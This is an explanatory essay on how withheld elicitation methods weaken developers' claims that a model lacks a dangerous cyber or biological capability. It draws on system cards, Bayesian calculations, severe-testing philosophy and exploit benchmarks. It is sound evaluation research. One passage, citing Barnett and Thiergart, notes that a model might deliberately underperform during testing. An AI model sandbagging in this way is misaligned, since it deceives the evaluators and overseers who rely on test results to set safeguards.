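# Why withheld elicitation methods weaken claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

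## What elicitation is and why its details are withheld

Before releasing a new AI model, developers test it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or attacking a computer network on its own. A trained model often does much better with careful instructions, suitable software and enough time than when it is simply asked a question. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. Developers and outside testers often publish the outcome of a test but withhold some or all of the elicitation details, which weakens some conclusions much more than others.

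Two statements by OpenAI illustrate this. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, was "unable to produce functional critical severity exploits" in any of the widely used, well-defended programs on which the company had tried it. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to carry out an attack, and a system card, or model report, is a developer's published account of a model's test results. In September, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that a newer model, Astra, had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and had built working exploits from them. Neither account gives the prompts, the code of the software that ran the model or the amount of computing used.

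Withholding the method does not weaken the statement about Astra much. Astra's browser exploit ran commands on the host machine, so a reader knows that some method was enough without knowing which. The statement about Sol tells a reader only that a method nobody outside OpenAI can inspect was not enough. The model may have lacked the ability, or the prompts may have been poor or the runs too short. OpenAI concedes this in general terms by calling its results a lower bound, since more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different software might bring out more. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said that the model had produced no complete exploit of the Chromium and Firefox browsers "under the conditions tested", and a reader would need to know those conditions to judge the failure.

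A negative finding is a report that a model failed a task, and a negative claim is the further conclusion that the model lacks the capability.

### One attempt from start to finish

A dangerous-capability test gives the model a task that stands in for a step towards harm, lets it try under fixed conditions and scores its output. The score measures the model's potential to contribute to harm. *FUSE* (2026), an academic framework for such tests, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an adversary along a path to misuse. It distinguishes this ability from harm itself, which also depends on the user's intent and any filter on the output.

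Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one test in unusual detail. The test, which came from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, gives the model a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an experiment that is not described. The model must predict the numbers for further sequences, then design new sequences that would score as high as possible. Anthropic treats success as an early but insufficient sign that a model could design novel biological sequences, a skill that contributes to several kinds of threat.

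The attempt begins with a prompt, which Anthropic calls minimal but does not print. The model works in a container (a sealed-off computing environment) with standard scientific software and a GPU, a chip suited to machine learning. It can use tools for two hours and can read and write up to one million tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model writes code, a program called the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses what to do next. The scaffold also supplies the tools, the memory and the loop in which the model acts. Anthropic's account of the task does not describe the scaffold.

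At the end, the model submits its predictions, its designs and a written report. Dyno grades them with the same rubric it used for 57 human participants. The two scores are the rank correlation between predicted and true values, and the true value of the best sequence proposed. Anthropic ran eight attempts and compared the average with the 75th percentile of the human scores and with the top human score. Mythos 5.1's average exceeded the 75th percentile on both scores, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction.

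Anthropic then ran the task again with the same model under easier conditions. The model could read eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and it had 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. Its results improved on every measure.

Anthropic had published the token budget, so outsiders could challenge it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, suggested that one million tokens may have been too few. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50, compared this with wages of $150 to $250 an hour for a human specialist, and estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. (Two to three hours at those wages would cost six to fifteen times $50, before adding the cost of the GPU.) They agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the model, but found it hard to be certain without more information whether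 this test had drawn out its full ability, and they asked for scores at larger budgets.

### The techniques

To see what each technique does, suppose someone asks a model to find the mistake in a tennis club's accounts, a 600-row spreadsheet that does not balance.

Better prompting might mean telling the model to go month by month and write down each subtotal. A tool might be a Python interpreter, which adds up the columns so that the model doesn't have to. With repeated attempts, the tester asks ten times and keeps an answer that makes the books balance, which works well here because a right answer is easy to recognise. A scaffold could feed the model one month at a time, store its notes and return any error messages. In a multi-agent set-up, one copy of the model proposes a culprit and another tries to refute it. More computing might mean letting the model write two hundred pages of working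 instead of two.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists most of these techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, and cites research in which they improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and says current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. A tester who did well with last year's model may therefore do badly with this year's without knowing it.

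Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training a finished model further on chosen data or tasks, in this case perhaps a few hundred sets of club accounts with the mistakes marked. Training can also reduce refusals. A model trained to be cautious about anything that looks like financial advice may decline to open the spreadsheet, and the tester then learns nothing about its bookkeeping. This is a real obstacle when testing dangerous tasks, so developers prepare a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Anthropic took several of its scores on tasks related to known biological weapons from such a model because refusals had lowered the results.

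### Where negative claims appear and what rests on them

The claims with the most direct consequences are in model reports. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the company's CB-2 threshold. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework.

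Government institutes publish negative findings too. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of three OpenAI models and had them attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Academic papers report scores on question sets and simulated tasks, and readers may likewise infer from a low score that a model lacks the capability.

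Private testing firms also report findings, which can be hard to reconcile with a developer's. The security company Irregular wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the capabilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but OpenAI reports that the same model broke a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Readers cannot tell from the two published statements whether Irregular meant something stricter by "hardened", used different targets, or got less out of the model than OpenAI's own experts did.

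A negative claim can affect which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI placed Sol below that level partly because the search for exploits failed, and it extended the conclusion to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they were less capable on related tests. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing any internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It later delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

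A developer can also avoid relying entirely on a negative claim. Anthropic held its CB-2 judgment "with some uncertainty" and gave Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than its weaker models have, which reduces the potential harm if the judgment is wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another approach, from one developer's safety policy, that risks relying too much on a negative finding. The developer will run deeper tests if preliminary ones cannot rule out a hazardous capability, and the policy mentions elicitation only for the deeper tests. Under that wording, a weak preliminary test could wrongly rule out a capability and so prevent the stronger test that would have corrected the error.

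### What testers keep back, and why

Testers can separately withhold the test questions, the elicitation method, the amount of effort or the result. Anthropic has not published the RNA sequences or their scores, but it explains what kind of task they belong to. The method consists of the prompts, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning. Effort is the tokens, attempts and working time spent using that method. For the search that Sol failed, OpenAI describes the method in outline, as software that can pursue many lines of investigation in parallel, but describes the effort only as "high test-time-compute" and campaigns lasting several days. Testers withhold results less often, but Anthropic redacted many of its internal measures of how far AI speeds up the company's research from the public version of its August 2026 risk report.

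The most serious reason to withhold an elicitation method is that publishing it may help the people whose misuse the test is meant to assess. A prompt that gets a workable laboratory protocol out of a model could do the same for anyone with access to that model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, and says in the same passage that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. This reason applies to prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning data, and to some test questions and transcripts. It hardly applies to the amount of effort spent, because an attacker learns very little from knowing that a team made eight attempts of a million tokens each.

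Commercial secrecy explains a little more of the withholding. A scaffold or fine-tuning recipe that improves a model on a dangerous task may well improve it on paid work too, so a developer has a business reason to keep it secret. Test data can also be commercial property. OpenAI used a proprietary set of laboratory results to test how well GPT-5.6 predicts which proteins bind. Figures for computing might reveal something about a company's costs, although Anthropic evidently considered its token budgets safe to publish.

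Another reason to withhold details is contamination. Once test questions are on the internet, they may enter the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case from ExploitBench, a public set of known flaws in a browser component. Astra received the description of one flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled another flaw, published weeks or months later, and used that one to run its code. OpenAI concluded that Astra's perfect score on the benchmark might be inflated, and built an internal set of 20 flaws disclosed too recently for the model to have learned about them in training. Contamination is a good reason to withhold questions and answers, but almost no reason to withhold the scaffold or the number of attempts, because reading about those would not bring a model closer to the answers.

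Some details are probably missing only because the reports are already long. For its internal hacking challenges, OpenAI mentions a Linux machine with common attack tools and a harness (another word for a scaffold) through which the model calls them. A few more sentences seem unlikely to have created any danger, and reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) are meant to close such gaps.

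Developers seldom explain why they omit a detail, so a reader who finds no token budget cannot tell whether the developer judged it hazardous, thought it valuable or forgot it. Marked redactions are more informative because they show that something is missing. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes an appendix identified only as redacted. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw five passages missing from the public version of that report. Readers of the public version still do not know what those passages contain, but they know that an outside body has read them.

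## Why a success proves more than a failure

How much a missing prompt or token budget matters depends on whether the test succeeded or failed. A capability claim concerns a task T, such as building a working exploit for a hardened browser, and a budget B, which is everything a user of the model may put into the attempt, including tokens, money, working time and skill. The right size for B depends on whose use of the model the claim is about. The claim that the model can do T within B is existential, so one method that works within B establishes it. The claim that the model cannot do T within B is universal. It is true only if every method within B fails, and a failed test covers only the methods that somebody tried.

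Astra's browser exploit settles an existential claim, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's failure leaves a gap between the methods that OpenAI tried and the universal claim.

Evaluators often treat a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety without explaining why. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that the usual procedure is for developers to test a model on proxy tasks and act if it succeeds, which assumes that a model is unlikely to be dangerous if evaluators cannot get it to perform well. That assumption is safe only if the evaluators drew out what the model can do, and only if nobody could cause the harm without the ability that the proxy measures. The arguments below concern the first condition, elicitation, so T will mean the tested task itself.

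A success also has limits, because it shows what a model can do with a particular method. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for finding software flaws around a very small model, and it found all nine weaknesses they had planted in a program. Without the handcrafted parts of the pipeline, the same model found none of the nine when the researchers required a crash as proof, and two when they accepted a correct line of source code. The nine successes show what the model can do with those handcrafted parts, but not that it could do the same with a plain prompt.

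### What it is for a model to have a capability

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a test score is evidence of a capability only given a theory of what being capable at the task means, and that evaluators usually leave this theory unstated. Developers often present scores as direct measurements. The existential reading is one such theory, and it has a counterpart in philosophy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), citing the philosophers Harding and Sharadin among others, distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. A good swimmer asleep on a sofa is not swimming, but can swim. Similarly, a model that fails to perform may still have the competence.

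In the philosophical account behind this distinction, a model can do a task if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. Those conditions include the prompt, the scaffold and the procedure for choosing each next token. Changing them can greatly affect the model's performance without changing its competence.

Reliability matters because a model can succeed by luck. A program that picks tokens at random has a tiny chance of printing a working exploit, but nobody would say it can write one. One success therefore establishes a capability only when luck is an unlikely explanation. Luck is unlikely to explain an exploit that runs commands on the host machine, but it could easily explain one right answer to a multiple-choice question.

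The account also requires that the model be attempting the task. This assumes nothing about the model's mind, only that its output is best explained as directed at the task, which a tester can check by changing the input. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly, but it would also have answered 57 if the user had changed 23 to 24, so its answer is not evidence that it can add. The requirement also means that a refusal does not count as a failed attempt.

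Under this definition, a model still has an ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, so it is no easier to establish that a model lacks the ability. In the accompanying evaluation procedure, testers try several sets of conditions and conclude that the model lacks the ability if it succeeds reliably under none of them. But the definition covers every set of conditions, and the testers will have tried only some.

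### The asymmetry in numbers

No failed attempt proves that every elicitation method would fail, but a failure after months of expert work can be stronger evidence of that than a failure after an afternoon.

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model can do T within B. Let s be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it reports a success if the model has the capability, and f its false-positive rate, the probability that it reports a success if the model does not. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the model has the capability, given the test result.

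After a failure: P(capable) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

After a success: P(capable) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

In the first formula, p(1 − s) is the probability that the model is capable but fails the test, and (1 − p)(1 − f) is the probability that the model is incapable and fails it. The formula gives the share of all failures that come from capable models.

If p is 0.3, then 300 of 1,000 models have the capability. When the false positive rate f is about 0, all 700 incapable models fail the test. With a strong test (s = 0.9), 30 capable models also fail. They are 4% of the 730 failures, so a failure lowers the chance that a model has the capability from 30% to 4%. With a weak test (s = 0.3), 210 capable models fail, which is 23% of the 910 failures.

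For successes, let f be 0.01, so 7 of the 700 incapable models pass each test by mistake. The strong test also passes 270 capable models, so a model that passes it has a 97% chance of being capable. The weak test passes only 90 capable models, but a model that passes it still has a 93% chance of being capable.

A reader who knows nothing about the elicitation does not know which value of s to use. If the reader considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the average is one half, so the reader should expect the test to miss 150 of the 300 capable models. A model that fails the test then still has an 18% chance of being capable.

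| Sensitivity of the test | Chance of capability after a failure | Chance of capability after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 93% |
| Unknown, every value equally likely | 18% | 96% |

(Using f = 0.01 in the failure column as well changes none of the rounded figures.)

Hidden effort therefore matters much more to a negative conclusion than to a positive one. With the weak test instead of the strong one, the chance of capability after a failure is almost six times as high, while the chance after a success is only four percentage points lower, although the weak test seldom succeeds. If f is 0, s cancels out of the success formula and the chance of capability after a success is 1 for any test that can succeed, which is another form of the existential claim.

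This depends on f being small. If memorised answers or lenient grading raised f to 0.1, the chance that the model has the capability would be 79% after a success on the strong test and 56% after a success on the weak one. A reader would then have good reason to ask how the testers got the success.

The effect of a test's strength also depends on the prior probability p that the model has the capability. If the model almost certainly lacks it, with p = 0.05, a failure lowers that probability to 0.5% after the strong test and 4% after the weak one, a difference that would change few decisions. With p = 0.6, the figures are 13% and 51%. Not disclosing the elicitation effort therefore does the most harm when the capability was plausible to begin with, which is also when a developer has the most use for a negative claim.

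Publishing the method helps readers estimate the test's sensitivity, s, though it does not make the test any stronger. A developer that knows s was 0.9 can conclude that there is a 4% chance the model has the capability, while a reader who sees the same result without knowing the method would estimate 18%. Readers who trust the developer to test thoroughly will end up somewhere between the two, but they are relying on the developer's reputation for the part of the argument that the report leaves out.

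### Why more runs do not close the elicitation gap

A capable model can fail a test because the testers made too few runs, or because none of their methods was good enough. Too few runs cause sampling error, which can be estimated statistically. If a model has probability r of succeeding on each independent run, the probability that n runs all fail is (1 − r)^n. When all n runs do fail, setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives an upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, so a model that never succeeds in 30 runs has a limit of about 10%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming to have no complications.

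EconoTimes reported that GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. If Sol had 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 22% on its success rate.

Detecting a low success rate takes a very large sample. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates this for sets of harmful requests that testers use to see whether a model complies. A model that produced harmful output once in every thousand requests would have a 73% chance of producing none in a set of 313. Testers would need about 3,000 requests to bring that chance below 5%.

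The calculation also requires a count of independent trials, which published results do not always supply. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero results from several developers and finds that their counts measure different things. An OpenAI figure counts repeated runs of one task. An Anthropic figure counts tasks, and the model passes a task if any of 30 attempts succeeds. In a Gemini report, the number of attempts per challenge varies from 5 to 30. It would be a mistake to put all of these into the same formula as if they were independent trials. If a developer reports 0% with no count and no rounding convention, readers cannot be sure that there were no successes.

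Even a correct limit applies only to the configuration tested, which is one combination of prompt, tools, scaffold and token budget. Testers can make the limit as small as they like by adding runs, but a different scaffold might still succeed most of the time. For example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw in a benchmark's original set-up and 71% at the first attempt with a new scaffold. Thousands more runs in the original set-up would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

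A simple model shows how the two kinds of error combine. Let q be the probability that, if the model is capable, the testers' method is good enough to bring the capability out. Suppose that a good enough method succeeds in a fraction r of runs and any other method never succeeds. Then

s = q[1 − (1 − r)^n]

As n grows, s approaches q but never exceeds it. With r = 0.1, q = 0.3 and the same prior of 0.3, the chance that the model has the capability if every run fails is 26% after 10 runs, 23% after 30, and still 23% after 300. If q is 0.9 instead, the chance is 6% after 30 failed runs. After the first few dozen runs, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the method, and a reader who knows only the number of runs cannot reduce it.

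### Absence of evidence and severe tests

The medical statisticians Altman and Bland made a similar complaint in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). They objected to the habit of calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. The word implies that the trial showed the treatments to be equal, when usually it only failed to show that they differ. They cited a review of 71 such trials, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

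One of their examples is a trial that compared a drug with an injection procedure for patients with bleeding from swollen veins. A sample-size calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the researchers enrolled 100. If the difference they considered worthwhile really existed, the trial had a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance, yet they concluded that the treatments were equally effective. In the formula above, a failure with s = 0.05 lowers a 30% chance to 29%.

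Mistakes of this kind long delayed recognition of the value of clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack. Altman and Bland recalled that only five of 24 trials had found a significant benefit, although the trials together showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

Readers of the bleeding trial could work out how weak it was because they knew how many patients it had and how many it needed. A model report that omits the elicitation method is like a trial report that omits the number of patients. Even if the report included the method, readers could not judge the test's strength as precisely as a trial's, because a statistician can calculate a trial's power from its sample size, but no such calculation exists for prompts and scaffolds.

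A general principle from the philosopher Deborah Mayo covers both cases. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that probably would have found the claim false if it were false. When a model fails a test of T, the test's severity for the claim that the model cannot do T is s, the probability that the test would have produced a success if the model could do T.

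*Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) uses the principle to work out which claims a negative result supports. Suppose researchers want to know whether the average concentration of lead in a population's blood exceeds 12 units. They take 100 samples and will report an excess if the sample average is above 12.4. The sample average is 12.3, so they report no excess. This result barely tests the claim that the true average is at most 12.1, because a sample average of 12.3 or lower would occur about 84% of the time even if the true average were just above 12.1. It is very good evidence that the true average is at most 13, because a true average of 13 or more would almost always have produced a higher sample average.

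A failed elicitation can be a good test of a narrow claim but a poor test of a broad one. OpenAI's search was probably a fair test of whether Sol readily builds browser exploits with the company's own tools in a few days. It was a weaker test of whether Sol can build them with any method a well-funded attacker might find. OpenAI's phrase "under the conditions tested" limits its claim to the narrow version.

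Mayo and Spanos quote the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who thought that a failure to reject a hypothesis could count in its favour if the test had at least a 0.95 probability of detecting an appreciable error. If the prior probability that a model has the capability is p = 0.3, a failure to elicit it with a test that sensitive leaves a 2% chance that the model has it.

Mayo would not accept the prior p, because severity measures how well a test has probed a claim and does not assign the claim a probability. She disagrees with statisticians who measure evidence by a Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two competing hypotheses. One of her objections applies directly to negative findings. A single white swan fits the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white infinitely better than the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it hardly tests the 90% figure, because many other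 percentages would also fit.

A failed test can mislead in the same way. A reader may count it as strong evidence of incapacity because it fits the hypothesis that the model lacks the capability far better than the hypothesis that the model has it and displays it whenever asked. That comparison omits the most important hypothesis, that the model has the capability but these methods did not draw it out. The formulas account for this because 1 − s includes the chance that the methods were inadequate. To judge that chance, a Bayesian and a follower of Mayo need the same missing information about the methods.

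### Is every failure worthless?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, come close to the view that no failure supports a claim that a model lacks a capability, since nobody can try every method. They accept that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound. Testers have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation is optimal, and further fine-tuning or a new scaffold might turn a failure into a success. They argue that more thorough testing of the current kind would not overcome this limitation.

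They are right that testing cannot prove a universal claim. They also write that a failure to elicit a capability "does not on its own provide strong evidence" of its absence, but that depends on the test. A failure leaves the prior unchanged only when s equals f, meaning a capable model is no more likely to pass than an incapable one. On any better test, a failure is some evidence of incapacity, and when s = 0.9 it is strong evidence.

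Requiring proof that every possible method fails would also rule out negative claims about any model on any task. Nobody could even say that an old model small enough to run on a phone can't design a novel pathogen, because an untried prompt might work. Since no model could meet this standard, it wouldn't help anyone decide which models need stronger safeguards.

Even people who stress the limits of testing draw conclusions from failures. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) warn that safety evaluations give only a lower bound on risk, because testers cannot always elicit a model's full capabilities. In the same paragraph, they write that finding no dangerous capabilities and consistent refusals "strongly indicates that the model poses minimal risk", and that such a model is probably safe to release for anyone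 to download. Both statements can be true only if the testers elicited the model's capabilities well.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception when the concern is misuse by people. Evaluators then need to consider only what people can get out of the model, so a failure is informative if the evaluators are better at elicitation than the attackers. They might be better because they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. In the terms used here, the evaluators restrict the claim to a budget B and then argue that s is high within it. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought this argument could hold in principle but was extremely unlikely to hold for the evaluations of the time. They see no comparable limit for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found or might deliberately underperform during the test. In that case, a failure is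 much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, however hard the evaluators worked.

The remaining objection is that s is always a judgment, because nobody can calculate the chance that testers overlooked a better scaffold. The testers can still give reasons for a high estimate, such as the variety of methods they tried and whether extra effort had stopped improving the results. Outsiders can assess those reasons only if they know what the testers did. This is why Barnett and Thiergart, in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to state and defend the assumption that their elicitation was adequate. Without such a defence, they say, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

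That rule is a little too strict, because even the uninformed reader in the example had reason to lower their estimate from 30% to 18%. But an 18% chance that a model can do something severely harmful is too high to justify weaker safeguards.

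## When a success also needs its method

A success is convincing without its method only if a model that lacks the capability would rarely pass the test. If the false-positive rate f is 0.2 instead of 0.01, and the reader again starts from p = 0.3, the chance that the model has the capability rises to only 39% after a success on the weak test (s = 0.3) and to 66% after a success on the strong test (s = 0.9).

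### Results that outsiders can check

Some outputs can be checked by anyone, however they were produced. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false and gave a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture held that if a map moves points in space according to polynomial formulas, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the move. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so no map can undo it.

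A patient reader can confirm this with pencil and paper. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the verification extremely quick. He also thought brute force was highly unlikely to have found such a map, which makes luck a poor explanation too. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* noted that mathematicians had accepted the result before anyone published the prompts or the model's output.

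A working exploit can be nearly as easy to check if testers run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the target. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws on which OpenAI tested Astra. The grading software gives the exploit a challenge it can pass only by controlling the program, then repeats the challenge with the program's memory arranged differently, so an exploit that merely contains a leaked memory address fails.

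Anthropic's attack on HAWK shows what such a check can establish about harder work. HAWK is a digital signature scheme: the signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to derive a key that can sign from the public key. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers had offered as a target, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

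A sceptic can check the attack by generating a new HAWK-256 key pair and running Anthropic's released code on the public key. The Hacker News (2026) reported an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The code then signs a message with the private key it recovered, and the official reference software checks the signature. A false success is almost impossible, so f is about 0 for the claim that the attack works on HAWK-256.

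Nobody can run the attack on the full-size versions of HAWK, so *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) relies on a mathematical argument and an estimate of the computation required. Readers had reason to trust this part too, because HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

Anthropic's other result that day was harder to verify. Mythos Preview had made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack needs the encryptions of about 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody will ever carry it out. Anthropic instead ran a complete attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, measured parts of the real one and projected the total. Two of its researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The cryptographer Matthew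 Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK code, while the AES speed-up is an analysis on paper that may or may not survive once someone works out every detail. He also warned that models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. A reader who saw the claimed AES speed-up without the paper would have little reason to believe it.

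### What a correct result leaves open

The forged HAWK signature shows that the attack works, but not how much of it the model devised. The signature would have passed the same check if a specialist had quietly suggested the central idea. To judge the model's contribution, readers depend on Anthropic's account of the human role. According to that account, a researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional advice on things like how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

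Most of the attack had also come from published research. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack, and Mythos Preview found one. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that finding the right direction is the harder part, and that a human reached similar results later that week. The finding is therefore strong evidence that the model could complete a nearly finished attack with a non-specialist managing it, but much weaker evidence that it could have found the direction on its own.

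For AES, Anthropic went further and printed the prompts. The model at first refused to look for an improvement because it considered one impossible, and the researcher repeatedly told it to aim higher and not to change the target. A reader can see that these messages contain encouragement but no cryptography. If Anthropic had reported only "minimal human guidance", readers would have had to guess how much of that guidance was expert help.

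Hints in the prompt raise a similar problem. ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, gives the model the source code of a program, a description of its flaw and an input that triggers the flaw. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack, but a poor way to test whether it can find the flaw. Someone who read only a headline saying that the model "hacked" the program would not know which of these it had done.

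The model may also have seen the answer in training. *AgentXploit* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, used publicly known flaws and does not claim its tests were free of contamination, since nobody outside the developer knows what the underlying model was trained on. The researchers removed names, comments and original file paths from the code but left the flaw in place, which makes a memorised case harder to recognise. They also required an attack that ran successfully against a specific version of the software, so reciting a published description was not enough. Together, these measures limit how much of a success memory could explain, but they do not rule it out.

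### Guesses and lenient graders

Repeated attempts help both capable models and models that are only guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten independent random guesses include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. If the testers count the question as solved when any of the ten answers is correct, f is 0.94, and a pass would raise a 30% chance of capability only to 31%, even if every capable model passes.

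The same scoring rule can be fair for an exploit, because an attacker can see which of ten attempts got into the machine. Someone who needs the answer to a multiple-choice question has no way to tell which of ten answers is right. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts the testers allowed and whether a real user could identify the successful one.

Mistakes in the grading can be just as damaging. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that faulty tasks and scoring rules can make agents look better or worse than they are by up to 100% in relative terms. For example, τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. Corrections to *CVE-Bench* (2025), which tests attacks on 40 critical flaws in web applications, reduced its overestimate of performance by 33%.

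A grader can also be too lenient for one claim but strict enough for another. In ExploitGym, the model has to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called the flag. Claude Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags, but a second check showed that it had used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. The other 69 are successes if the claim is that the model can break into the program, but false positives if the claim is that it can exploit the flaw it was shown.

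### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

An early study of AI hacking shows how several of these doubts can apply to one result. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 against 15 real software flaws reproduced in a sandbox. "One-day" means that the flaw is public but the target has not yet been repaired. When the agent received the official description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models and two standard vulnerability scanners scored zero.

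The researchers counted a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, and judged the attempts by hand. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Their whole agent was 91 lines of code. They withheld the prompt from the public version at OpenAI's request, but offered to give it to people who asked.

Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those, which partly answers the worry about memorised solutions. But the agent could also search the web. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and linked from the official database entry. He concluded that the agent had probably looked up existing exploits and adapted them. When he gave GPT-4 only the official description of one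 flaw, it failed, because the description left out a detail that the public exploit supplied.

Rohlf did not prove that the agent copied. The failed attempt covers one flaw and one person's prompting, so it is itself a weak negative finding. But outsiders could not check whether the agent copied, because the researchers had released neither its code nor its outputs. The study supports the claim that GPT-4, with web access and a description, could carry out attacks on known flaws. It does not establish that GPT-4 could write those attacks itself, which is what many readers took the 87% to mean.

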